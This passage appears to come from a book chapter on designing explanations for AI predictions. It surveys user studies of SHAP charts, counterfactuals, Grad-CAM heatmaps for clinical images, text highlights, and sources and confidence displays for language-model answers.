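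The two levels would work well on a screen, with "Your job" as a heading and the specific reason beneath it. But renaming can't solve every problem. If the model uses an external risk estimate, calling it "income" is false, and in a US refusal notice it would also misstate the reason for the refusal. The developers may have to build the model from different columns, which is why the study argues that explanation begins with the choice of data.

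Some awkward names come from encoding, because many models need a category such as housing split into yes-or-no columns (owns a home, rents, lives with family). A tenant may then see on the chart that "lives with family: no" raised her risk. Because SHAP contributions add up, the designer can sum the three and show one bar, "Housing: rents". The total may differ a little from what SHAP would give if it treated housing as one feature, but the bars still add up to the prediction.

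The system also needs to group near-duplicate features before it ranks them. If the bank's table contained both today's balance and last month's average balance, the 12 points might split into two bars of about 6 each. These would be barely longer than the bar for time in the job, and the applicant could miss how much her savings mattered.

How far an interface should group features depends on the reader's next task. For online courses, Zytek and colleagues found it useful to combine measures such as completed work into "participation", provided people could see where the figure came from. Clinicians predicting complications after heart surgery found some summary features harder to interpret than the original measurements. Security analysts wanted the log entries behind the features because they had to investigate the web domains a machine had contacted. A group heading should therefore expand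 to show the underlying values, and the interface should mark any value the system filled in because the real one was missing.

Derived columns also cause difficulty when users prefer different measurements. *Transferable XAI* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who thinks in terms of body mass index and a patient who would rather see height and weight. The index combines both measurements, so relabelling its bar isn't enough. The system has to calculate a separate explanation in terms of height and weight and work out how the two explanations relate.

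### What context to add

A customer can understand the name of a feature, such as the age of her car, without knowing why it matters to an insurer. Bove and colleagues (2022) tested several kinds of added context, and Bove's doctoral thesis, *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique* (2023), gives the details.

The interface explained the price of a car insurance policy with one card per feature. Each card showed the customer's value for that feature and how many euros it added to or took off the price, according to SHAP. One version also had an introduction that explained how the system set prices and how to read the cards. It added a sentence from an insurance expert to each card on why the feature can affect the price. It also included an extra card stating that the model did not use the customer's gender, which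 the form had asked for.

Another version let people explore by sorting the cards, for instance to put the features a customer can change first, or by looking up the price for another feature value, such as a different car. A third version had both the context and the exploration, and a fourth had neither.

Eighty people with little knowledge of AI or insurance each used one of the four versions to advise a fictional customer and answered 22 questions about the explanations.

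| | With context | Without context | With exploration | Without exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 22) | 15.49 | 14.34 | 14.68 | 15.13 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 6) | 4.68 | 3.96 | 4.53 | 4.11 |

Adding context and adding exploration each made people significantly more satisfied. Context may also have improved understanding, but the gain of about one question was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Exploration did not improve understanding. Bove concludes in the thesis abstract that both make explanations more intelligible, but this is true of exploration only if satisfaction counts as intelligibility.

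Adding a sentence of context to each feature is a better use of effort than adding interactive controls. An expert can write each sentence in a few minutes, and it works for every customer. Interactive controls take more work, so they are worth adding only if they have some other benefit, such as letting customers find a cheaper policy.

### When a counterfactual serves better

Trying other values means searching for a counterfactual by hand. A counterfactual is the smallest change to the input that produces the desired output, subject to limits on what the person can alter. Given a precise definition of this goal, the system can do the search instead. It looks for the application x′ that minimizes Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| / sᵢ, among those that the applicant could realistically submit and the model would approve. Here xᵢ is the applicant's current value for feature *i*, and sᵢ is how much that feature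 typically varies between applicants. Dividing by sᵢ keeps one dollar of income from counting as much as one year in a job.

Take the applicant with the 24% risk, who has to get below 20%. Suppose the typical variation is $20,000 for balance, $25,000 for income and five years for time in the job, and that the system has found the smallest sufficient change of each kind:

| Change | Size | Can she make it? |
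|---|---|---|
| Time in job from 1 year to 3 | 2/5 = 0.4 | Only by waiting |
| Balance from $4,000 to $14,000 | 10,000/20,000 = 0.5 | Yes |
| Balance to $10,000 and income to $60,000 | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | Perhaps |
| Income from $50,000 to $80,000 | 30,000/25,000 = 1.2 | Unlikely |

With no limits on which features it can change, the system would recommend that the applicant have been in her job for three years. Once the designer rules that out, it recommends a balance of $14,000, which lowers her risk to 19%. This result depends on which features the designer lists as changeable and how the system measures the size of a change, and the applicant sees neither. If finding another $10,000 is harder for her than finding a better-paid job, the recommendation is wrong for her even though the calculation is correct.

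Showing more than one option therefore makes sense, and Bove's thesis reports that non-experts found several counterfactuals easier to understand than one. The designer still has to state how long the advice holds and what else must stay the same, as on the explanation cards.

Counterfactuals are a better choice than feature contributions for readers who want a different result and can act to get it. They aren't useful when a prediction depends on things nobody can change, such as age and medical history. Feature contributions suit readers who want to know what drove the prediction, such as a loan officer checking whether the model relied on something implausible.

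### Mistaking a contribution for advice

The most common mistake with a contribution chart is to read it as a counterfactual. The applicant sees "+12" beside her balance and concludes that fixing her balance would cut her risk from 24% to 12%. But adding $10,000 lowers her risk only to 19%. The 12 points come from comparing her balance with those of applicants in general, many of whom have far more than $14,000. The chart also shows her income counting in her favour, so she might think raising it wouldn't help, but an income of $80,000 would get her the loan.

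Collaris and colleagues measured how common the mistake is. They asked participants what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. Nobody can tell this from SHAP contributions alone, yet 91% of participants predicted a rise or a fall. Some may have relied on common sense, for instance that more crime makes houses cheaper. This is also risky, because the model may not behave like the housing market.

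LIME may encourage the confusion because its charts look much like SHAP charts. When the simple model that LIME fits is linear, its coefficients serve as the scores, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes. Such a score therefore suggests how the prediction would respond to a small change in a feature, whereas a SHAP score does not. Readers can't tell from the chart alone which kind of score it shows.

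Professionals make similar mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. Some used SHAP and others used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate effect for each feature, so charts can show each effect directly. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they set the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age.

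On average, participants spotted 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only three of the 11 noticed that two columns recorded the same facts about education and so split the importance. One participant saw the jump at 38 and admitted not knowing why it was there, but decided that it "makes sense" because the chart showed it.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists by Kaur and colleagues, only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score on a chart of a single prediction meant, and another 16.4% got it partly right. More than half did not understand it at all, and many mistook it for the prediction itself. For about half the respondents, the researchers shuffled the feature names so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These respondents had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they did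 not rate it as less ready for use.

People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use. This probably doesn't contradict Collaris and colleagues' finding that AI knowledge brought no benefit. Their participants came from a general online panel and rated their own knowledge, while everyone in this survey had worked with machine learning.

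Respondents also read the GAM's charts more accurately than SHAP's, and with less effort. The two sets of charts explained different models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the charts from that of the models. But the models were almost equally accurate on this table (0.907 for the GAM and 0.904 for the other), so a team with similar results could use the GAM and do without SHAP.

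## Explaining predictions from images

A bar chart showing how much each input contributed to a prediction works for a loan file because an input such as "balance" means something on its own. A small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 positions, none of which has a meaningful label. Designers therefore draw the contribution scores on the image as a heatmap. The heatmap shows which part of the image mattered, but the reader has to work out which feature of that part affected the prediction. If the colour covers a dog's ear, the model may have responded to the ear's shape, its fur or the sharp edge against the sky.

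### How Grad-CAM draws a heatmap

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies, 39 of which used Grad-CAM, the most common method. Grad-CAM works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. Each layer applies many filters, and each filter detects a pattern and produces a grid, called a feature map, with high values where that pattern appears. Filters in early layers detect simple patterns such as edges, while those in later layers detect larger ones such as parts of objects.

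Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, describe the following steps:

1. The network processes the image and gives a score *y* to the class of interest, such as "dog".
2. For every cell of every feature map in the last convolutional layer, the method calculates how much *y* would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. This is the gradient.
3. It averages the gradients over each map *k* to get that map's weight, αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, where Z is the number of cells and Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value in row *i* and column *j*.
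4. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero.
5. Software stretches the resulting grid to the size of the image and colours it.

In an invented example, a network has only two feature maps of four cells each. The first responds to floppy ears and has a weight of 0.5 for "dog". The second responds to whiskers and has a weight of −0.25. The photo shows a dog at the top left and a cat at the bottom right.

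| Cell | Ears, value × 0.5 | Whiskers, value × −0.25 | Total | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 → 0 | 2 → −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 → 0.5 | 2 → −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 → 0 | 6 → −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

Only the top left cell is coloured. Because the maps were added together, the heatmap doesn't show that ears produced the colour, and a real network adds up hundreds of maps. The last step also removed the cat, so it appears to have played no part even though it counted strongly against "dog". A designer who wants to show the competing evidence has to compute a second heatmap for "cat".

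The colour comes in soft blobs because the method stretches a coarse grid over the image. In VGG, a widely used network, the last convolutional layer has a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so each cell stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels in the photograph above. Stretching the grid smooths the edges without adding detail. Selvaraju and colleagues used this layer because it offers the best compromise between identifying what is in an image and showing where it is, as later layers lose information about position. The edge of a blob on an X-ray is therefore not a reliable outline of a tumour, and a small lesion may fit inside a single cell.

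Selvaraju and colleagues also combined Grad-CAM with a finer, pixel-level method. In their example, the combined image highlights the stripes of a tiger cat. This leaves the reader much less to guess, but they still have to infer that the stripes mattered to the prediction.

### Predicting the model from its heatmaps

If heatmaps explain a model, seeing them should help people predict what it will do next. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested this with 64 people with technical backgrounds. Participants predicted whether a network would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 photos. For each photo, they could consult 12 similar ones with the network's results, and half of the participants also saw heatmaps for those 12.

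Participants with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time and those without them 55.1% (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photo in 14. Both groups overestimated the network's accuracy, predicting that it would be right in 67.3% of cases when it was right in 42.9%.

The heatmaps did change what people paid attention to. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. In the group that saw heatmaps, 83.9% of the listed features were ones a heatmap can mark, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% in the other group. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that brightness and contrast can also affect a prediction, but a heatmap can't mark them because they belong to the whole image. People who see heatmaps may therefore stop considering such features.

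*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment that helps explain when heatmaps work. Participants saw 15 training images in three rounds, with or without heatmaps. After each round, they predicted the model's answers for new images shown without explanations. The experiment compared six heatmap methods on three tasks, with about 240 people per task. The table shows how often people predicted correctly after the last round.

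| Task | No explanation | Grad-CAM | Best of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a model that relied on the background | 62.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6% | 82.4% | 86.3% |
| Kit fox or red fox, with many model errors | 58.8% | 54.1% | 62.6% |

Several methods helped significantly in the husky and leaf tasks, but none did in the fox task. In the husky task, knowing which area the model used was nearly enough, because anyone can see that the coloured area is snow. In the fox task, a heatmap might mark the ears of both species, and the reader would still need to know whether long or rounded ears counted as "kit fox". Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. With only three tasks, this is a good hypothesis rather than an established rule. They also found that the most faithful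 heatmaps were not the most useful, so a developer can't choose a method for users from its technical scores alone.

Heatmaps also do little to help people notice when a prediction is wrong. In *HIVE*, a set of tests with 950 participants, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed people predictions for bird photos, with the species names hidden so that nobody could rely on knowledge of birds. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, participants accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. In a second task, they saw heatmaps for four possible species and had to pick the right one. They chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model's answer was correct but only 26.4% when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. There was no group without explanations, so the heatmaps may not have caused people to accept wrong predictions, but they did little to prevent it.

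Müller's review found similarly mixed results. Of the 47 studies that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 26 reported a benefit, 33 no effect and 14 harm, and many reported more than one of these. The user's task accounted for much of the variation. Heatmaps usually helped people judge the model or predict its output only when the model was wrong, whereas they usually helped people classify images themselves only when the model was right. A developer looking for the model's errors therefore has more to gain from heatmaps than a doctor who needs to avoid being misled by those errors.

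The newest comparable experiment, *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026), compared heatmaps with line drawings that a program made from photos of faces. The 176 participants saw each picture for a fraction of a second and chose which of six expressions it conveyed. Heatmaps were the worst at conveying the model's answer, and the only type of picture that didn't improve with longer viewing. They were at a disadvantage because they were shown without the photo underneath, which a sensible interface would include, but the result does show how little a heatmap means by itself. The drawings have a different weakness, because the program adjusts its strokes to fit both the photo and the predicted label. A drawing can therefore look like a good reason for "angry" without showing how the model reached that answer.

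### Doctors reading scans

Doctors know far more about chest X-rays than crowd workers know about birds, so one might expect them to notice when a heatmap marks the wrong place. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The Hospitalist reports that each viewed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 to see only the predictions. Some predictions came from a normal model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

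Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises the result as showing that explanations did not offset the harm. The two-point difference in the bottom row was not statistically significant, although the confidence interval includes a benefit of up to about seven points. Even a seven-point benefit would have left clinicians worse off than with no AI.

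According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations did highlight irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a clinician who sees a coloured patch over bone still has to work out that the model may be using signs of old age. Ribs and lungs also overlap on a chest X-ray, so a patch over one covers the other. People in the husky experiment could notice the snow across 15 images, but each of these clinicians saw only a few biased predictions. This kind of bias is easier to find by reviewing many heatmaps before release than by relying on each doctor to spot it while treating patients.

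Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, compared two types of explanation for chest X-rays. As Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes, 220 physicians each read eight cases with advice from a simulated AI. Of these, 132 were radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. The AI either drew a box around the suspicious area or showed similar images from earlier patients. (Prinster and colleagues call the similar images a "global" explanation, although they support a single diagnosis.)

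According to RSNA, the radiological society that published the study, when the AI was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time if it explained its prediction with boxes on the image and 85.3% if it showed similar images. When the AI was wrong, those figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%. On these figures, boxes would give higher average accuracy than similar images with any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time. But physicians also agreed with the AI more quickly when they saw a box, whether or not it was right, so they scrutinized its predictions less.

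Radiologists shared this tendency with the other physicians. The effect of expertise on accuracy depended on the type of explanation and the confidence the AI displayed, so the study doesn't support a simple rule such as showing boxes to radiologists and similar images to everyone else. Prinster and colleagues also found that the type of explanation affected physicians without their knowing it, which is a reason not to choose between designs by asking physicians which one influenced them less.

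Some experiments have found clearer benefits. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw the AI's assessment with an explanatory heatmap averaged 83.8% balanced accuracy (the mean of the success rates on diseased and healthy lungs), compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the assessment. Both groups found 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The success rate on healthy lungs was about 77% with heatmaps and 68% without. Heatmaps suit this task well because a radiologist can check the marked spot for a lesion.

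In medical imaging, most of the benefit may come from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first unaided, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a heatmap as well. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. Without the prediction-only stage, the heatmap would have appeared to add six percentage points instead of less than one.

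### Marked regions with clinical terms

A heatmap shows only which parts of an image influenced a prediction, and the obvious remedy is to add a description of what is there. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda et al., 2024) describes a system that marks regions of a skin lesion and names the features in them in terms dermatologists use, such as thick branching lines. A dermatologist can then disagree with a specific part of the explanation. For example, she may accept that a region matters but see no branching lines in it.

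In Chanda and colleagues' study of 116 clinicians, explanations raised confidence and trust but did not significantly improve accuracy beyond what the AI's diagnosis alone had achieved. As the researchers expected, clinicians trusted the system more when its reasons matched their own, but the correlation was only 0.087, so this match seems to explain very little of the trust.

A later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find better diagnoses. The 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, and their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with AI alone. That is less than half an image per dermatologist, but it could still matter over thousands of patients. Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists looked at more points in the image when they disagreed with the AI, which suggests that disagreement made them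 work harder.

Clinical terms help only readers who know how to apply them. Zhang and colleagues taught ten people without medical training the usual warning signs of melanoma, including asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour and a diameter over 6 mm. One of them still couldn't tell from a photo alone whether a lesion counted as large. A skin-checking app for the public should therefore show the measurement next to the threshold ("8 mm; over 6 mm is a warning sign") instead of "large diameter".

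Terms for individual regions may also not be enough to explain a diagnosis that combines several findings. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* studied scans used to determine how far a cancer has spread. An explanation tied to individual lesions helped radiologists verify them but didn't show why the lesions together indicated a particular stage. The explanation radiologists trusted most followed their own clinical reasoning, though it also took more mental effort to read.

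An interface can also show what mattered in an image by changing it. The altered copy, called a counterfactual, might be the same X-ray without signs of pneumonia. In an experiment described in the review of medical imaging, 118 people without medical expertise understood such pictures better than two kinds of heatmap and trusted them more. The designer has to make sure that the copy changes only what matters, because if the program also brightens the image, readers will compare the wrong things.

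### Similar images and the readers who can judge them

An interface can also show earlier images that the model treats as similar and leave the comparison to the user. This works well only if the model's measure of similarity is based on the features that matter to the user. A model might match two tissue samples by the colour of the stain when the pathologist cares about the shape of the glands.

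*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai et al., 2019) describes a search tool for pathologists that retrieves similar tissue images from past patients. Pathologists could refine the results by selecting a region, choosing good examples or asking for images that showed more of a clinical feature. Compared with a conventional version, they found the images more useful for diagnosis and trusted the tool more, with no loss of accuracy. Some also used the controls to test the algorithm and find out whether a strange result was its mistake or their own. The benefit therefore came from being able to correct how the tool judged similarity, which a fixed set of images doesn't allow.

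Some models predict by matching parts of a new image to typical parts from the training images, called prototypes. Kim and colleagues asked people to rate such matches for one of these models and found that people's ratings barely correlated with the model's (0.06). *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people are unreliable at rating a vague quality on a fine scale, and that the test hid information the models use. Both criticisms of the number are fair, but users of a real interface would have to make the same vague judgement.

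In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) tested what happens when people can't judge how similar images are. They showed 96 English speakers handwritten digits that a network had labelled, each with the three most similar training images as an explanation. Half the digits were ordinary Arabic numerals, and half were numerals in Kannada, an Indian script the participants were not expected to know. Participants saw a printed model of each numeral before they began. The network had mislabelled 9 of the 21 digits in each set.

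| | Familiar digits | Unfamiliar digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels recognised as correct | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of the examples for wrong labels (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

The percentages leave out undecided answers. An English speaker knows that a 2 with a loop at the bottom is still a 2, but when she sees a slight difference between two Kannada numerals, she doesn't know whether it makes them different numbers. Participants spent about 15 seconds on the wrong labels in both sets, so they didn't make up for not knowing the Kannada numerals by looking longer. They rated the examples as fairly helpful even where they missed most of the errors.

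Everyone in the experiment saw examples, so it can't show whether people would have done better or worse without them. Ford and Keane cite earlier research with familiar digits in which examples made wrong labels look less wrong. For lay readers, a designer could add pictures that show how much a class can vary, along with a near miss from another class, and mark the stroke that separates them. In an experiment with a sketch-recognition program, summarised by Alqaraawi and colleagues, examples of the expected class improved people's opinion of the program, but comparisons with other classes did not always do so, possibly because they exposed its limits. Such comparisons are still worth including if the reader has to catch errors.

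### Written explanations from vision-language models

A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, can describe a scan in words and explain why it points to a diagnosis. Unlike a heatmap, it can name a feature, describe its shape and relate it to the patient's history. But it can write just as fluently about a feature that isn't there, which may help explain why the practitioners in Kayser and colleagues' study relied too much on such text.

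The format of a model's explanation can also affect diagnosis. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports on a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues, in which radiologists made the best diagnoses when a language model laid out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when the model gave a differential diagnosis, a list of possible conditions, even though doctors routinely write such lists themselves. A format's familiarity to doctors is therefore not a reliable sign that it is safer. One possible reason for the result is that separate steps give radiologists more places to notice a mistake than a list of plausible conditions, which offers little to check against the image.

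Software can check some of the text before a reader sees it. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026), in *ExCritique*, a tool for inspecting large numbers of such explanations, use three scores from 0 to 1:

- *Visual fidelity* turns the claims in the text into questions, such as "Are the ears rounded?", and has another model answer them from the image. The score is the share of claims it confirms.
- *Contrastiveness* measures whether the text favours the chosen answer over the alternatives. Suppose "it has large ears and a bushy tail" supports "kit fox" with a probability of 0.6 and "red fox" with 0.4. The score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6, which is low for an explanation that is supposed to tell them apart.
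- *Concept attribution* is the share of the relevant things in the image that the text mentions, which catches explanations that are true but leave out the decisive detail.

These scores can be wrong too, because other models calculate them. In a test, 16 AI researchers and practitioners found more problems with explanations and scores when exploring them in charts than when using a spreadsheet. A clinician won't have time for such checks, so the developer should do them before release. Linking each claim in the text to the image region it describes would be more useful to the clinician, because she could check the claim against the image. She still wouldn't know whether the model used that region for its prediction, since a model can describe an image accurately but rely on something else to make the prediction.

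## Explaining predictions from text and the output of language models

Readers understand a highlighted "terrible" at once, which makes text look easier to explain than images, but a word's meaning depends on the words around it. In a restaurant review, for example, "good" counts against the restaurant when it is part of "not good". Readers' own opinions about which words matter also affect how they read the explanation.

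### A restaurant review explained three ways

Suppose a model labels this invented review as negative: "The waiters were lovely, but I would not eat here again." An interface could explain the label in three ways.

| Explanation | What the reader sees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Word highlights | Strong colour on "not", weaker colour on "but" and "again" | How the words work together |
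| Selected passage | "I would not eat here again" | The praise for the waiters, and which word in the passage was decisive |
| Written reason | "The reviewer liked the staff but does not plan to return, which outweighs the praise" | Any evidence that the model weighed the two points this way |

In "could not have been better", the word "not" would help make a review positive. A highlight can't show how "not" combines with the other words, because the method has to divide the words' joint effect among them, as SHAP did with the loan applicant's balance and time in her job.

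Highlighting a passage keeps its words together, and the developer can test the passage by giving the model nothing else. If the label stays the same, the passage is sufficient. Other passages might be sufficient too, and readers can't tell from the highlighting whether a passage is enough to produce the label or was only one of several influences. A caption such as "these words alone give the same result" would tell them.

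Only the written reason expresses the contrast between the waiters and the decision not to return, but someone who had never seen the model could have written it.

### How people read highlighted words

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people read colour highlighting as intended. They showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from English reviews, with the words shaded in stronger or weaker red. For each sentence, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important one word had been to the model. The shading was random, so a word's length or meaning should not have affected the ratings.

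Colour strength had by far the largest effect, so people understood the basic idea. But they also rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word gets a larger patch of colour. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings too, which suggests that people partly reported what mattered to them. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important.

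Word length also affected ratings in a study where 25 German speakers rated sentences for a fact-checking task, and in a third study that used computed rather than random scores. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found the same effect with Wikipedia sentences and SHAP scores. A word's position in the sentence mattered only in the German study, so designers have less reason to account for it.

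Schuff and colleagues found that showing a separate bar for each word removed the effect of length, but not most of the other effects. Bars are practical for a single sentence, but in a long document they would draw readers' eyes away from the text. Marking a few whole passages in one colour may work better there, because readers would not have to compare the shades of individual words, but the studies did not test this.

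### Highlights and agreement with the model

Even someone who reads the colours correctly may not make better decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports a study that recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks. In two, workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and in the third they answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The logic questions came with written explanations, because highlights can't show that two statements contradict each other.

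The study used examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, because with a much better AI, participants could do well just by agreeing with it. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, better than either. When the words that supported the answer were also highlighted, people were right 88% of the time.

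Showing explanations was not significantly better than showing the AI's confidence alone in any of the tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people corrected more of the AI's mistakes when they saw highlights. Most people found those mistakes easy to spot, which may have taught them to rely on the AI less.

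Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for the opposite answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the doubtful answers less often, but their accuracy did not significantly improve, perhaps because knowing that an answer is doubtful isn't enough to work out the right one.

Highlights may persuade less than prose. In the tutoring study, *AI Knows Best?*, written reasons increased overreliance but highlights did not. However, a newer kind of highlight, tested in *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), was persuasive too. Language models marked the key facts in a question and the places in the answer that used them. Sixty-three students then checked answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Each student saw ten answers, either all with highlights or all without.

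| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers judged right | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers judged wrong | 55% | 72% |

On these figures, highlights increase the share of answers that people judge correctly if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. But people also accept more wrong answers with highlights. For example, with a model that is right 90% of the time, they would accept about 4.5 wrong answers in every 100 answers, compared with 2.8 without highlights. That increase might be acceptable for homework help but not for checking a contract.

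### Sources for generated text

Much of what language models write has no single label to explain. A summary or a reply to an open question consists of hundreds of words, and the model predicts each one from the text before it. Interfaces therefore usually add something to the text, such as sources, a statement of confidence or limits, or the model's own account of its reasoning. Sources and confidence help the reader decide whether to believe the text, but they don't explain how the model produced it.

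*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared sources with written explanations. The 308 participants answered difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a language model that was right half the time. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the model.

| What came with the model's answer | Model right | Model wrong |
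|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Written explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

The study used questions that most people get wrong, which is why the wrong answers were so convincing. Written explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased it only for right ones. When people saw both explanations and sources, they agreed with wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither.

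People clicked on a source for only 22% to 28% of the answers that included sources, so part of the effect may have come from the mere presence of links. Some participants said that links made an answer more credible, which is a problem if the links are bad. The sources in the experiment were real and relevant, but Kim and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of AI search engines that found frequent inaccurate citations and unsupported statements. Since most readers won't check the sources, a developer should check that each one supports the sentence it is attached to.

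Participants also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation, for example, included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. An interface could look for such contradictions and point them out, which would be especially useful in long answers, where readers might miss them.

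People may check the evidence more if they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence in the same window as an AI's verdict on whether a claim was true. Their 208 participants each assessed eight claims and decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. Each claim came with two documents that opened with a click, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. The task differed from the one in Kim and colleagues' experiment, so the layout may not be the only reason for the higher figure.

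Warren and colleagues' participants who also saw a written explanation opened fewer documents, but they were not significantly more likely to accept wrong verdicts. The researchers think access to the evidence protected these participants. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because every participant had access to the documents.

The documents did not name their publishers, and participants tried to guess how reliable the documents were. Some took statistics as a good sign, but an unreliable source can easily include them too. An interface should show who published the evidence and when.

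### Confidence and limits

Warren and colleagues also displayed the AI's certainty as a percentage. Participants used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty, so they paid attention to the number. But it was easy to misread. One verdict, "False" with 31% certainty, sounds as if the claim is probably true. The percentage came from how the model divided its probability between "true" and "false", not from the chance that the verdict was right.

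A confidence percentage needs a definition, and the developer needs to check it against results. If an interface shows 80%, about 80 of every 100 such answers should be right. Because their model's raw scores did not meet this standard, Bansal and colleagues used separate examples to adjust the scores before showing them to anyone.

Explaining the uncertainty in words did not clearly help. In Warren and colleagues' study, participants who read an explanation of which passages agreed or conflicted with the claim relied on the AI about as much as the other participants did, and some found the explanations confusing.

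*Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (Łajewska, Spina and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations of sources, confidence and limitations together. In the study, 160 crowd workers each read ten short answers like those a search assistant gives and rated their usefulness on a four-point scale. The researchers had put errors, bias or gaps into some answers and made some explanations wrong.

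They also compared a textual and a visual form. The textual form gave the system's confidence and any limitations in sentences after the answer. The visual form showed the confidence as bars like those for a phone signal and put the limitations in a warning box. Both forms showed the source in the same way, as a passage that readers could expand.

Usefulness ratings did not differ between the two forms. People rated the answers as more useful without an explanation, whether the answer was sound or flawed. Łajewska and colleagues suggest that the explanations took effort to read or made people more critical. Being more critical would be desirable when the answer is flawed, but the ratings were also lower for sound answers.

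Only 32 of the 160 participants saw answers without explanations, so the result needs repeating. The ratings are also questionable, because participants rated the source explanation differently in the textual and visual versions even though it was identical. When the source did not support the answer, nobody mentioned it in their comments. The experiment is a good reason to keep explanations short or hide them until the reader wants them, but a weaker reason to remove them, because an answer that people find useful may still be wrong.

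### The model's account of its own reasoning

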